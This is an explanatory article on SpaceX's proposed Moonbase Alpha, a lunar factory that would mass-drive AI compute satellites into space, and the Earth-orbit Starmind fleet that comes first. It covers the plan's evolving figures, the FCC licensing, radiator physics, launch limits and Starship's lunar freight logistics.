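# Elon Musk's plan for a Moon base and a lunar factory that launches AI satellites

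## What Musk proposed and how the plan took shape

Moonbase Alpha is Elon Musk's name for a permanent Moon base that his rocket company, SpaceX, proposes to build. As Musk has described the project since early 2026, a factory there would make satellites that carry AI processors, and an electromagnetic launcher would send them into space. The aim is to add more computing power for AI than rockets could lift from Earth. The base, factory and launcher do not exist yet, and they are the last stage of a roadmap that starts with AI satellites built on Earth and launched into Earth orbit. SpaceX described the lunar stage to investors in its S-1, the registration document it filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public in June 2026.

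The plan has six linked parts: chip plants on Earth, Starship flights, a Moon base, a factory, a mass driver and the satellites operating in space. Starship, the very large rocket that SpaceX designed for full reuse, carries processors from the chip plants to the Moon, along with machinery and anything else the site cannot make. It reaches Earth orbit with its tanks nearly empty, so it needs in-space refueling by tanker flights before it can land heavy freight on the Moon. The freight is used to build up the base, which supports the factory. The factory's raw material is regolith, the loose dust and broken rock that covers the Moon. Gerut (2026) reports in *'Pure insanity'* that SpaceX's filings propose extracting materials including aluminum, titanium and silicon from it, with chips and some other materials still coming from Earth. A mass driver, which is a track of electromagnets, then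 accelerates each finished satellite to launch speed without a rocket. The Moon has no air to slow the satellite, and its escape velocity, the speed needed to leave a body for good, is only about 2.38 kilometers per second, compared with 11.2 for Earth.

SpaceX calls its product an AI compute satellite. It carries processors, solar panels to power them, radiators to shed their heat, and laser links to pass data along. Many of these satellites linked together would do the work of a data center on the ground, so the group is called an orbital data center. The first ones are to fly from Earth into low Earth orbit, which extends up to about 2,000 kilometers above the ground. The lunar factory would build the same kind of satellite, mostly from local material. The share of a Moon-built satellite's mass that must still come from Earth is its imported fraction. This fraction matters a great deal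 because Starship has to land every imported kilogram on the Moon.

### SpaceX, xAI and the watt

Musk founded SpaceX in 2002 and the AI company xAI in 2023. xAI makes the chatbot Grok, and in 2025 it merged with X, the social network formerly called Twitter. On February 2, 2026, SpaceX announced that it was acquiring xAI in a deal that reportedly valued the combined company at $1.25 trillion, according to Scientific American. In July, xAI changed its name to SpaceXAI, Pulse 2.0 noted. According to The Space Review's *Musk's Moon mania*, Musk said he wanted the merger to create one company that could both launch orbital data centers and use them. SpaceX would gain a customer for more satellites than anyone else has a use for, and xAI would gain a supply of power that its competitors lack.

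Musk gives all his figures for AI hardware in terms of the electricity it draws, because his argument centers on power. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he called electricity the limiting factor for AI and predicted, as Fortune reported, that "we'll be producing more chips than we can turn on." Power figures are also useful for sizing the solar panels and, because nearly all the power ends up as heat, the radiators. But they are a poor measure of useful work, because newer chips do more computing per watt than older ones. A gigawatt of AI in 2030 should do a good deal more than a gigawatt today.

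Slashdot's *Musk Predicts SpaceX Will Launch More AI Compute Per Year* reports Musk's estimate that 330,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips need roughly a gigawatt of generating capacity on the ground. Musk has said elsewhere that a rack of 72 of these chips draws about 140 kilowatts at peak. At that rate, 330,000 chips would draw about 640 megawatts. The remaining third or so of the gigawatt goes to networking, storage, cooling on the hottest day of the year and spare generators. A satellite needs no cooling plant or spare generators, so a gigawatt would probably power more chips in orbit than on the ground.

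Musk's figures are nearly always rates of deployment. "A hundred gigawatts per year" means adding hardware that draws another 100 gigawatts each year. American AI data centers used about four gigawatts in total in 2024, and a Deloitte study that The Space Review cites projects 123 gigawatts by 2035. A terawatt is 1,000 gigawatts, about twice the average electricity consumption of the United States.

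### From science station to satellite factory

The name Moonbase Alpha predates the plan. In July 2017, Musk told a conference that a base on the Moon was the way to get the public "really fired up." A few months later, at the International Astronautical Congress in Adelaide, he presented the rocket that later became Starship, said it could support a lunar base, and called that base Moonbase Alpha. The name comes from *Space: 1999*, a 1970s British television series about the crew of a lunar base. Musk complained in Adelaide that it was already 2017 and nobody had built such a base, but he gave it no industrial purpose.

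For years afterward, Musk put Mars first. In January 2025 he posted that SpaceX was going "straight to Mars" and that "The Moon is a distraction," according to Slashdot's *Elon Musk*. This was awkward for NASA, which had by then awarded SpaceX more than $4 billion to land Starships on the Moon, according to The Planetary Society's *The Space Advocate Newsletter, Februrary 2026* (2026). In a May 2025 talk at Starbase, SpaceX's launch site in Texas, Musk outlined a campaign of 500 Mars landers for 2033, each carrying 300 tons of payload. He mentioned the Moon only in passing, describing Moonbase Alpha as one of the "cool things" to do along the way and a "gigantic science station."

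Musk's earliest traceable statement about satellite factories is a post of November 2, 2025. *Earth Orbit Is the Next Data Center*, a newsletter by the commentator amuse on X, paraphrases the post as projecting about 100 gigawatts a year launched from Earth within four to five years, and eventually 100 terawatts a year with lunar manufacturing and mass drivers. Later that month Musk raised the figure for Earth launches, posting that Starship should be able to deliver around 300 gigawatts a year of solar-powered AI satellites to orbit, according to Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Has An Out-Of-The-World Solution For Solving AI Power Crisis* (2025).

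Musk gave the 100-terawatt figure in a post on the weekend of December 6 and 7, replying to an investor's estimate of SpaceX's value. He wrote that satellites with onboard AI processors would be the cheapest way to run AI in under three years, and that a megaton of them a year, at 100 kilowatts each, would add 100 gigawatts. That total assumes each satellite weighs one ton, which Musk did not state. Benzinga's *Elon Musk Targets 1 Megaton Per Year For AI Satellites* (2025) reports that he also proposed building satellite factories on the Moon and launching the satellites with a mass driver instead of rockets. Space Explored's *What is a Type II civilization?* (2025) quotes the end of the post, where Musk wrote that the plan "scales to >100TW/year of AI" and allows "non-trivial progress towards becoming a Kardashev II civilization."

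That last phrase recurs in almost every later version. In 1964, the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed ranking civilizations by the energy they use. A Type I civilization uses all the energy its planet receives from its star, and a Type II civilization uses the star's whole output.

Within a week, on December 12, SpaceX's finance chief, Bret Johnsen, told employees that the company was preparing for a possible share sale. The message, which The Space Review's *SpaceX, orbital data centers, and the journey to Mars* quotes, listed four uses for the money, in this order: a very high flight rate for Starship, AI data centers in space, Moonbase Alpha, and missions to Mars.

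Musk's memo announcing the xAI merger on February 2, 2026 is the fullest early statement of the plan and the source of most of the figures in circulation. For the Earth stage, Musk gave 100 kilowatts of computing power per metric ton of satellite, whereas the December post gave 100 kilowatts per satellite. At that rate, a million tons a year would provide the same 100 gigawatts. Exterra JSC's *SpaceX Acquires xAI to Build Space-Based AI Data Centers* gives the payload as 200 tons per Starship flight, and Telecompetitor describes launches every hour, which together would come to about 1.75 million tons a year. The memo also gives one terawatt a year as the level that launches from Earth might eventually reach.

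Musk wrote that refueled Starships could land "massive amounts of cargo" on the Moon, allowing "a permanent presence for scientific and manufacturing pursuits," and that lunar factories with a mass driver could put "500 to 1000 TW/year of AI satellites into deep space." This range is five to ten times the figure in the December post, and Musk does not explain in the memo how he derived it. At the memo's figure of 100 kilowatts per ton, 1,000 terawatts a year would require ten billion tons of satellites annually, roughly five times the world's yearly steel output. Lighter satellites would reduce the tonnage, but ten billion tons is more than three million times what all the world's rockets now lift in a year. That comparison uses Musk's estimate, reported by Gerut, that SpaceX delivers about 2,500 tons a year to orbit, 80 to 90 percent of the world's total.

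Musk repeated the range that week in a podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel. According to Gigafact's *Elon Musk*, he said he saw no way to launch 500 to 1,000 terawatts a year from Earth, but that it could be done from the Moon. Patel also suggested that 100 gigawatts would take on the order of 10,000 Starship launches a year, and Musk agreed. At the memo's compute per ton, that implies 100 tons per flight, half the memo's payload.

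On February 8 Musk posted that SpaceX had "already shifted focus to building a self-growing city on the Moon" instead of Mars. heise online's *Elon Musk's about-face* notes that The Wall Street Journal had broken the news before the weekend. In the post, which SpacePolicyOnline's *Musk Embraces the Moon* (2026) prints in full, Musk said a lunar city was possible in less than ten years, while one on Mars would take more than twenty. Ships can leave for Mars only every 26 months and take six months to arrive, but they can leave for the Moon every ten days and arrive in two days. He said SpaceX could therefore learn from its mistakes much faster on the Moon, and that work on a Mars city would begin in five to seven years. In a second post, on February 9, he added that the Moon offered a quick foothold in case of a disaster on Earth, and that ships for Mars would still leave from Earth because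 "fuel is relatively scarce on the Moon."

The travel times do not explain the change well, since they were the same in January 2025. The Space Review makes this point and suggests a financial cause, either a weaker case for funding Mars from the Starlink internet business or the demand for AI. SpaceX also faced political pressure. A White House order of December 2025 called for Americans on the Moon by 2028 and the first parts of an outpost by 2030, and SpaceX was late with the lander that NASA had ordered for the purpose. Neither February post mentions AI satellites.

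Two days later, on the evening of February 10, Musk combined the lunar city and the satellites into one plan in a talk to xAI's staff. The company posted a recording the next day. He said data centers in Earth orbit would grow by 100 to 200 gigawatts a year, with a path to perhaps a terawatt a year. To go beyond that, he said, "you have to go to the Moon," build factories there, and have a mass driver "shooting AI satellites into deep space" one after another. The Moon would also have a self-sustaining city, with Mars and other stars to follow. Conger and Mac (2026), who heard the meeting for The New York Times, noted in *Elon Musk wants to build an AI satellite factory on the moon* that Musk did not say how anyone would build the facility. A presentation in March described the same plan. Particle.news' *Musk Proposes Lunar Mass Drivers To Launch AI Satellites, Targeting Petawatt-Scale Compute*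 gives its scale in petawatts. A petawatt is 1,000 terawatts, so this matches the top of the memo's range.

Musk set out the plan most carefully in a 30-minute video from early June 2026, the month of the share sale. *Elon Musk shows detailed design of AI data center satellite* (Grush and Arroyo, 2026) covered the video on June 8, mainly for its drawing of the first satellite. The video also contains the only dated series of output figures, which Musk introduced as a best guess and "not a promise." According to The Singju Post's transcript, satellite launches from Earth would reach a rate of one gigawatt a year by the end of 2027, 10 gigawatts a year by the end of 2028 and perhaps 100 gigawatts a year by the end of 2029. The rate would later reach a terawatt a year, at a time that depends on chip supply. SpaceX and Tesla plan to build a giant chip plant, the Terafab, to provide those chips.

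Musk's plan turns to the Moon once Earth reaches its limit. He said the only way he could see to get "another 3 orders of magnitude" was a mass driver on the Moon, with solar panels and radiators made there. He was also more specific than before about what would come from Earth. The chips might, or "you could conceivably make the chips on the Moon," but most of the mass would have to be lunar so that nobody needs to haul it there. He did not say what fraction would be imported.

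The video also sets a target of harnessing a millionth of the Sun's output, as a step up Kardashev's scale. In Sozai's *JUST RECORDED*, a rougher transcript of the opening minutes, Musk calls this very adventurous but, as a share of the Sun's output, not adventurous at all. The Sun gives off about 380 trillion terawatts, so a millionth of it is 380 million. At the memo's rate of 1,000 terawatts added every year, a lunar industry would need about 380,000 years to get there, even if no satellite ever wore out. The memo's promise to harness "a non-trivial percentage of the Sun's power" therefore needs a factory that builds more factories over a long time.

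Musk seems to have had a similar plan in mind on August 4, during SpaceX's first earnings call as a public company. The new element was robots, which would scale up manufacturing on the Moon. That industry would then build the launcher, which he now called a "mass accelerator." He said that with the launcher, and with solar panels and radiators made on the Moon, SpaceX could probably reach "1,000 times the economy of Earth in terms of intelligence launched to space," and maybe a million times. Wall (2026), in *SpaceX serious about building factories on the moon*, adds that Musk gave no details about the robots, though Tesla's humanoid Optimus is the likely candidate. By then the satellites had a brand name, Starmind. Kovac, in *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX plans to build satellite factories on the moon*, reports that Musk also said Starship would lift over a million tons to orbit a year and "probably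 ultimately 10 million." At 100 kilowatts per ton, ten million tons a year equals the terawatt a year at which the lunar stage is supposed to take over.

By the autumn, the early stages of the plan had a possible paying customer. On November 7, NASA chose eight companies, including SpaceX, to compete for contracts worth up to $10 billion to carry equipment to the Moon for its own planned base. Three days later, *Elon Musk wants to build AI satellite factories on the moon* (Osmonbekov, 2026) discussed NASA's decision alongside SpaceX's plan. The article relied on the S-1 for its account of the plan, so it described the plan as it stood in the spring. NASA wants a place where astronauts can live and work. Its money could help pay for freight, power and communications, but it has not ordered a satellite factory.

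### What changed between the versions

| Date | What Musk wanted on the Moon | Yearly output from the Moon | Where the satellites go | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | A base | None | – | Overdue |
| May 2025 | A science station, on the way to Mars | None | – | None |
| Nov.–Dec. 2025 | Satellite factories and a mass driver | 100 TW, then "more than 100 TW" | Space | None |
| Feb. 2, 2026 | Factories and a permanent presence | 500–1,000 TW | Deep space | None |
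| Feb. 8, 2026 | A self-growing city | None | – | City in under 10 years |
| Feb. 10, 2026 | Factories, a mass driver and a city | More than 1 TW | Deep space | None |
| June 2026 | Production of panels and radiators, perhaps chips | 1,000 times 1 TW | Deep space | After Earth's limit |
| Aug. 4, 2026 | Factories run by robots | "1,000 times the economy of Earth" or more | Space | "Faster than you think" |

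The purpose of the base changed more than any other part of the plan. A science station needs a few buildings and a supply line, while a city that grows by itself needs nearly everything a country has. A satellite factory's needs fall between the two, depending on how much of the satellite it makes. Quartz observed after the February meeting that "factory" could mean a small shed for assembling imported parts or a whole industry that mines, refines, builds and repairs. Musk's June remark about mass rules out the shed but doesn't settle whether the city would exist to support the factory or the factory to support the city. He has argued both, giving survival as the reason on February 9 and computing power a day later.

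Musk has been fairly consistent about where the satellites would go, more so than the press coverage. The million satellites for which SpaceX sought a license in January 2026 would circle Earth at 500 to 2,000 kilometers. He said in the memo, the staff meeting and the June video that those launched from the Moon would go to "deep space," but he has not specified an orbit. Quartz reported that the mass driver would launch them "into orbit," which suggests an orbit near Earth. Kovac's report of the August call makes a similar slip, describing "radiation-based energy production" on the Moon where the transcript in The Standard Dispatch and Mail's *The Kardashev Scale* reads "solar and radiator production," meaning the manufacture of satellite parts.

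The output figures are the easiest to misread, because the same round numbers stand for different things. In the posts of late 2025, one hundred terawatts was a yearly rate. It is also the threshold for one of Musk's pay awards at SpaceX, but there it is a running total. Milled's *SpaceX & the Sentient Sun* says the award vests if the company's data centers in space draw at least that much power. SpaceX would need a century to reach that total at a terawatt a year from Earth, or five to ten weeks at the memo's lunar rate. The meaning of "one thousand" has also changed. In February it was the top of a range in terawatts a year, and in June it was a multiple of one terawatt a year, which is the same rate. In August it was a multiple of "the economy of Earth," measured in intelligence, which has no agreed conversion into watts.

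Musk has given dates for the Earth-launched satellites and the lunar city, but not for the lunar factory or the mass driver, so one can only estimate a range for them. If output from Earth grew tenfold every year from the end of 2027, it would reach a terawatt a year at the end of 2030, and by Musk's logic there is little need for lunar satellites before then. His post about the city points to a settlement by early 2036 at the latest. Musk's record suggests treating both dates as the earliest to expect. In 2016, as Conger and Mac recall, he said that SpaceX would send its first cargo to Mars by 2018.

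## The Earth-orbit data centers that come first

SpaceX will first build its AI compute satellites in Texas and launch them into low Earth orbit. It wants the lunar factory to extend that fleet, so whether the factory is needed depends on how far the fleet can grow without it.

Musk argues that electricity limits AI on the ground. In support, SpaceX told investors in its S-1 that American power generation barely grew between 2008 and 2023, while demand from data centers is now climbing fast. It added that solar panels in space can produce more than five times as much energy per square meter as panels on the ground, partly because they get continuous sunlight with no atmosphere in the way. *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?*, an analysis by the research nonprofit Forethought, argues that power on the ground does not look like a fundamental limit. Turbine makers may expand, and companies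 could go off the grid with some mix of gas, solar and batteries if they accept a higher price. If that is right, satellites will have to beat ground data centers on cost to win customers.

### A license for a million satellites

On January 30, 2026, three days before it announced the xAI merger, SpaceX asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses the radio links of American satellites, for permission to fly an orbital data center made up of as many as one million satellites. The FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX’s Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) describes satellites that would fly between 500 and 2,000 kilometers up, in shells as much as 50 kilometers thick. Lasers would carry data between them and to SpaceX's Starlink internet satellites, which would pass it to the ground. SpaceX also asked the FCC to waive its deployment deadlines and the bond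 that a company forfeits if it fails to deploy.

Some of the satellites would use sun-synchronous orbits, which pass near the poles and turn once a year so that they keep the same angle to the Sun. A satellite in such an orbit that follows the line between day and night gets almost unbroken sunlight. SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), the company's March reply to objectors, contains a sample layout of 998,240 satellites, with only half in sun-synchronous orbits. The rest would orbit at about 30 degrees to the equator and spend roughly a third of each lap in Earth's shadow, so they would need large batteries or have to pause work regularly.

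The FCC approved the fleet on November 25, 2026, over objections from the satellite operators Amazon Leo and Viasat and from the American Astronomical Society. SpaceX must deploy one satellite by November 2033, a tenth of the total by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040, according to Smith's *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers* (2026). The FCC approved altitudes only up to 1,002 kilometers, and the satellites may use radio only as a backup and in emergencies, according to CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation*. Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up* (2026) reports that SpaceX must also disclose twice a year how many satellites it has deployed and how many it has retired to the FCC.

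Canales (2026), an industry analyst who once worked for Viasat, points out in *Starmind* that the FCC asked for no bond but accepted SpaceX's debris plan only for altitudes below 600 kilometers. The FCC also put off deciding whether SpaceX may leave dead satellites in high orbits or in orbit around the Sun. In the March layout, every satellite flies at 686 kilometers or higher. SpaceX can start with a fleet below 600 kilometers, but it presumably needs another ruling before it can fill the orbits planned for nearly all of the million satellites.

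### AI1, a server rack with wings

SpaceX showed the design of its first model, AI1, on June 8, four days before its shares went on sale. The fleet's name, Starmind, followed later that month, according to *Another 'Star' is born* (Wall, 2026). SpaceX's *Starmind* page says each AI1 will supply its processors with 120 kilowatts on average and 150 at peak. It will measure 70 meters across the wings and 20 meters from top to bottom. Quartz (2026) reported that the solar panels produce 250 watts per square meter and 150 kilowatts in total, which implies an area of 600 square meters. According to TechSpot (2026), Musk compares the satellite's power draw with that of one rack of Nvidia's GB300 chips.

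Opinions on the difficulty of orbital computing vary, even within SpaceX. *Elon Musk wants to put 1 million AI satellites in space* (Howell, 2026) quotes Musk as saying "we don't think this is a super-hard problem" compared with the company's existing work, because the next Starlink satellites already have much of the technology. In the S-1, SpaceX called orbital computing "an incredibly difficult technical challenge that only we can solve at scale," and building one satellite may well be easier than reaching that scale.

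SpaceX has not stated AI1's mass, but it gives the compute per ton as 70 kilowatts. If that refers to average power, an AI1 weighs about 1.7 tons. If it refers to peak power, the mass is about 2.1 tons and the average falls to 56 kilowatts per ton. Either way, AI1 is well below the figure in the S-1, which assumes satellites "carrying over 100 kilowatts of compute power per metric ton."

Even 70 kilowatts per ton looks demanding. One of Nvidia's 72-chip racks for data centers on the ground weighs about 1.4 tons. SpaceX has to fit similar hardware into about two tons, along with 600 square meters of solar panel, a radiator, lasers and thrusters, so it will have to do without most of the rack's steel and copper.

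The design may have changed since. Basenor's *SpaceX Starmind AI Satellite* (2026), a retailer's blog post, reports that Musk raised the figures in July to about 160 kilowatts on average and 250 at peak, with batteries supplying the extra. SpaceX's page still listed the lower figures in August. If the mass stayed at 2.1 tons, the satellite would meet the S-1's assumption at peak, with about 117 kilowatts per ton, but would average only about 75. Bigger batteries would add mass, though, so the real gain is probably smaller.

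### Getting rid of the heat

A data center on the ground gives its heat to air or water. There is neither in orbit, and a vacuum is an excellent insulator, which is how a thermos flask works. The cold of space therefore helps less than one might expect. A satellite can lose heat only by radiating it as infrared light, and the Stefan-Boltzmann law gives the amount:

P = ε σ A T⁴

Here P is the heat radiated in watts, A is the radiating area in square meters and T is the surface temperature in kelvins, measured from absolute zero. The constant σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. The emissivity, ε, is the fraction of a perfect radiator's heat that the surface emits at the same temperature, and a good coating reaches about 0.9.

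Suppose AI1's radiator runs at 330 kelvins, or 57 °C, a reasonable temperature for liquid that has just cooled AI chips. Each square meter then radiates 0.9 × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × 330⁴, or about 605 watts. To shed 120 kilowatts, the satellite needs 120,000 ÷ 605, or about 198 square meters of surface. A flat panel radiates from both faces, so a panel of 99 square meters would be enough. But the panel also absorbs infrared from Earth, perhaps 12 kilowatts if it stands edge-on to the Sun at 600 kilometers, which raises the required panel area to about 109 square meters.

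The real radiator measures 110 square meters, according to Notebookcheck's *SpaceX lists AI1 satellite cooling specs for Starmind data center in space*, and SpaceQ describes it as double-sided. The close match is partly luck, since the temperature in the example is a guess, but it does show that SpaceX's figures are consistent with one another. If the 110 square meters counted both faces, the coolant would have to run at well over 100 °C, which is too hot for the chips.

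The heat a radiator sheds rises with the fourth power of its temperature, so one that runs 10 percent hotter, at 363 kelvins, sheds 46 percent more. At AI1's 150-kilowatt peak, its radiator would warm to about 73 °C, and at the 160-kilowatt average that Musk reportedly wants, it would stay near 79 °C unless SpaceX enlarges it.

Canales counts heat among the reasons to expect a pilot fleet at most, but the physics does not support that for a single satellite. Durability is more doubtful. SpaceX has doubled up the pumped coolant loops and shielded them against micrometeoroids, but nobody will be there to fix a leak. The area needed is also formidable. Adding 100 gigawatts a year with AI1s would take about 92 square kilometers of radiators and 500 square kilometers of solar panels every year. Musk hopes to make these large, simple parts on the Moon.

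### From a gigawatt to a terawatt

In the S-1, SpaceX kept the February memo's figures for the Earth stage, a million tons and 100 gigawatts a year, and wrote that reaching them would take "thousands of launches per year." SpaceX designed Starship's current version, V3, to lift 100 tons, so launching a million tons a year would take 10,000 flights, or about 27 a day. Musk accepted the 10,000 figure in February. By March 2026, SpaceX had launched about 7,400 tons in its entire history, including roughly 2,200 in 2025.

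The table applies the same arithmetic to the output figures from Musk's June video. The last two columns use SpaceX's current description of AI1.

| Compute added per year | When Musk expects to reach that rate | Tons per year at 100 kW per ton | Flights of 100 tons | Flights at AI1's 70 kW per ton | AI1 satellites at 120 kW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GW | End of 2027 | 10,000 | 100 | 143 | 8,300 |
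| 10 GW | End of 2028 | 100,000 | 1,000 | 1,430 | 83,000 |
| 100 GW | Perhaps end of 2029 | 1 million | 10,000 | 14,300 | 833,000 |
| 1 TW | No date | 10 million | 100,000 | 143,000 | 8.3 million |

SpaceQ reports that the company will try to keep up tenfold growth every year "over the next decade." Starting from one gigawatt, ten years of such growth would end at ten million terawatts a year, more than fifty times all the sunlight that falls on Earth, so the tenfold pace can only apply to the first few years.

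Launching a terawatt a year would take a Starship flight about every five minutes, or every ten and a half minutes if later Starships carry 200 tons, as SpaceX intends. The total matches the yearly tonnage that Musk expects Starship to lift eventually. By his figures, rockets from Earth can supply the first terawatt a year, and he told xAI's staff that SpaceX needs the Moon only for growth beyond that.

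In its S-1, however, SpaceX wrote that a lunar presence "will enable terawatt-scale annual AI compute growth." Musk thinks Starship can support growth on that scale without the Moon, so an investor who took the sentence literally would expect SpaceX to need the Moon sooner than Musk does. Perhaps the company meant tens or hundreds of terawatts, which would remove the conflict.

The threshold can also move, because it is tonnage multiplied by compute per ton. Ten million tons of AI1s would provide only 0.7 terawatts, while the same mass of satellites with 200 kilowatts per ton would provide two. Increasing compute per ton would therefore postpone the point at which a lunar factory has anything to add. Demand may not reach the threshold for a long time in any case. A terawatt of new compute each year would be about eight times the total that Deloitte projects for American AI data centers in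 2035.

### What could stop growth from Earth

Launch rate is the most immediate limit. Canales counts about 145 Starship launches a year that regulators have approved or cleared, across three sites. At AI1's compute per ton, each 100-ton flight carries seven megawatts, so if all of them carried AI satellites, they would add about one gigawatt a year, enough for only the first row of the table. This estimate is generous, because a rocket can carry less to a sun-synchronous orbit than to the lowest orbits, and SpaceX also needs Starship for Starlink and the Moon.

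Launch rate is less clearly a permanent limit. SpaceX expects to catch boosters at its launch towers and reuse them several times a day. A pad with three flights a day could support about 1,100 a year, so 10,000 flights a year would need nine or ten pads and 100,000 would need about ninety. A Starship burns somewhat over a thousand tons of methane per flight, and 100,000 flights a year would use around 4 percent of the world's natural gas production. These are enormous numbers for one company, but they don't rule the plan out. Noise, closed airspace and neighbors' complaints would probably become problems before fuel supply did.

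Damage to the atmosphere may be a more serious obstacle. In its March reply, SpaceX acknowledged "current gaps in scientific understanding" of what happens when satellites burn up. The company promised to start with far fewer satellites than the maximum, measure the effects and adjust. It also argued, fairly, that reusable rockets do less damage per ton than expendable ones, but the plan would multiply the tonnage by several hundred.

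Meteoroids bring roughly 15,000 to 20,000 tons of material into the atmosphere each year. If SpaceX launched a million tons of satellites a year and burned them up at the end of their lives, about a million tons a year would eventually come back down, at least fifty times the natural amount. Much of it would be metal, and scientists worry particularly about aluminum oxide, which can help destroy ozone. If SpaceX launched a terawatt of satellites a year, the total would be at least five hundred times the natural amount. Nobody knows what this much material would do, and no regulator has yet examined the question. SpaceX argued that the National Environmental Policy Act, which makes federal agencies study the effects of their decisions, does not cover operations in space. According to Smith, the FCC ruled that effects on the environment and on astronomy lie outside its jurisdiction.

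Of all the limits, this one is the best argument for the Moon. Satellites built there and sent into deep space would never burn up over Earth, and their Moon-made parts would not have to be launched through Earth's atmosphere. Retiring Earth-built satellites to orbits around the Sun would prevent the burn-up but not the launches, and SpaceX still lacks permission to do it.

Musk dismissed concerns about crowding in the June video, which Howell quotes: "Space is really big, so it's not like space is going to get crowded." In March, SpaceX calculated that the fleet would take up only 0.005 percent of the 1.1 trillion cubic kilometers between altitudes of 500 and 2,000 kilometers. The company drew a tube one kilometer wide around each of the 1,544 orbital planes in its layout. The tubes total about 55 million cubic kilometers, which does come to 0.005 percent.

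But satellites move through that volume at about 7.5 kilometers per second on paths that cross, so the danger depends on how often they meet and how many are out of control. In the March layout, each sun-synchronous plane holds more than 11,000 satellites, spaced about four kilometers, or half a second, apart. Since they all move in the same direction at the same speed, this can work as long as every satellite keeps its place, but one that dies will drift. SpaceX has a very good record here. By its own count, only one of its more than 10,000 satellites in orbit is inactive. It also plans to test new satellites at low altitude before raising them. Still, if one in a thousand failed after reaching its final orbit, there would be a thousand uncontrolled objects the width of an airliner. Air drag takes decades to bring down an ordinary dead satellite from 700 kilometers, and centuries from 1,000.

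The number of satellites is a bigger problem than the spacing. Ars Technica's *How hard is it to build orbital data centers, actually?* (2026) calculates that a million AI1s would supply 120 gigawatts. At the S-1's target rate, SpaceX would use up the license in about 14 months. To continue, it would have to build much larger satellites or get permission for millions more. At a terawatt a year, it would need 8.3 million more AI1s annually. Low Earth orbit seems likely to fill up before launches from Earth reach that level. That is a good reason to send satellites farther away, but a weaker reason to build them on the Moon, because a refueled Starship could also take Earth-built satellites into deep space, though that would require extra tanker flights.

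Chip supply is the limit that the Moon does least to relieve. At 72 chips per satellite, 100 gigawatts a year would require about 60 million of Nvidia's current chips, and a terawatt would require 600 million. SpaceX's answer is Terafab, which it announced with Tesla in March 2026 and which Intel joined in April. Terafab's long-term goal is to produce one terawatt of computing hardware a year. According to the S-1, however, SpaceX and Tesla have agreed only on a general framework and have not yet settled any specific project, timetable or budget.

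Even if Terafab met its goal, it would make only enough chips for one terawatt a year, which is also the limit Musk expects for rockets launched from Earth. The lunar output in his February memo would need 500 to 1,000 times as many chips as Terafab is meant to make. A mass driver would not solve that shortage, so either the chip industry on Earth would have to grow by a factor that nobody has proposed, or the Moon would need its own chip plants, which would be far harder to build there than panels and radiators.

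### Start dates and progress

SpaceX has given inconsistent dates for the first satellites. In the S-1, it expected to start deploying them "as early as 2028." On its Starmind page, the company says its Gigasat factory in Bastrop, Texas, could begin producing and deploying thousands of satellites as soon as late 2027. Notebookcheck reported in July that prototypes should fly in early 2027. The FCC's first deadline is November 2033, more than five years after any of these dates.

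Most of this is consistent if the prototypes fly in 2027, the factory opens late that year and regular deployment begins in 2028. Musk's forecast of one gigawatt a year by the end of 2027 does not fit. It would require the factory to build 23 satellites a day and Starship to make about 12 flights a month to launch them, at a time when, according to the S-1, deployment might only be starting.

By early December 2026, SpaceX had made progress on the rocket, license and computing hardware that the satellites need. Starship reached orbit for the first time on September 28 and released working Starlink satellites (Wall, 2026, *Wow! Watch SpaceX's Starship megarocket deploy satellites into orbit for 1st time*). That met the S-1's target of carrying payloads in the second half of the year. SpaceX received the license in November. On December 1, Nvidia announced Kyber Galaxy, a computing platform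 it designed with SpaceX for Starmind (Wall, 2026, *The heart of Starmind*). The first satellites can therefore use purchased chips while Terafab is still only planned.

On this evidence, a few prototypes in 2027 look plausible. Reaching a rate of one gigawatt a year by that December would take every Starship launch that regulators have cleared so far, and by Canales's count the rocket had reached orbit only twice. If SpaceX instead kept to the FCC's deadlines, with satellites no more powerful than AI1, the fleet would supply 12 gigawatts in late 2035 and 120 gigawatts in late 2040, which is still far less than adding a terawatt a year.

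## Carrying freight to the Moon with Starship

Before SpaceX can build a factory on the Moon, Starship has to land the machinery there. The rocket has two stages, which both burn liquid methane with liquid oxygen. The booster, called Super Heavy, has 33 engines and drops away about two and a half minutes after launch. The 52-meter upper stage, usually called the ship, carries the cargo on to orbit. SpaceX plans to catch the ship as well as the booster, using a pair of mechanical arms on the launch tower.

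### One delivery, leg by leg

The difficulty of a space trip depends less on distance than on how much the rocket has to change its speed. For a freight run to the Moon, the usual figures are roughly these:

| Leg | Speed change (km/s) |
|---|---|
| Ground to low Earth orbit | 9.4, including losses to gravity and air |
| Low Earth orbit to a path toward the Moon | 3.2 |
| Into low lunar orbit | 0.9 |
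| Lunar orbit to the surface | 1.9 |
| Surface back to a path toward Earth | 2.8 |
| Arrival at Earth | Small, because the atmosphere does most of the braking |

A Starship carrying freight to the Moon would presumably refuel the way SpaceX plans to refuel NASA's crewed lander. Under that plan, SpaceX first launches a depot, a ship that stores propellant in low Earth orbit. Tankers, which are Starships that carry only propellant, then fill the depot. Spaceflight Now's *NASA inspector general assesses agency's management of moon lander risk* (2026) describes a tanker launching about once a week, from pads in Florida and Texas. When the depot is full, SpaceX launches the lander, which docks with the depot and fills its tanks.

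Moving the propellant between ships is difficult. In free fall, liquid drifts around inside a tank, so the joined ships have to thrust gently to settle it over the outlet before pressure can push it through. Heat from the Sun and Earth also keeps boiling some of the cargo away, because at normal pressure methane boils at −161 °C and oxygen at −183 °C.

The ship then leaves for the Moon and coasts for several days. At the Moon, its engines have to do all the braking, whereas a ship returning to Earth loses nearly all its speed in the atmosphere. It also needs legs and fairly level ground, because there is no tower to catch it. In a March 2026 review covered by Spaceflight Now, NASA's inspector general noted that slopes near the lunar south pole reach 20 degrees, while NASA requires the landers to tolerate only 8. The inspector general warned that a ship as tall as a 14-story building might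 keep moving after touchdown and tip over.

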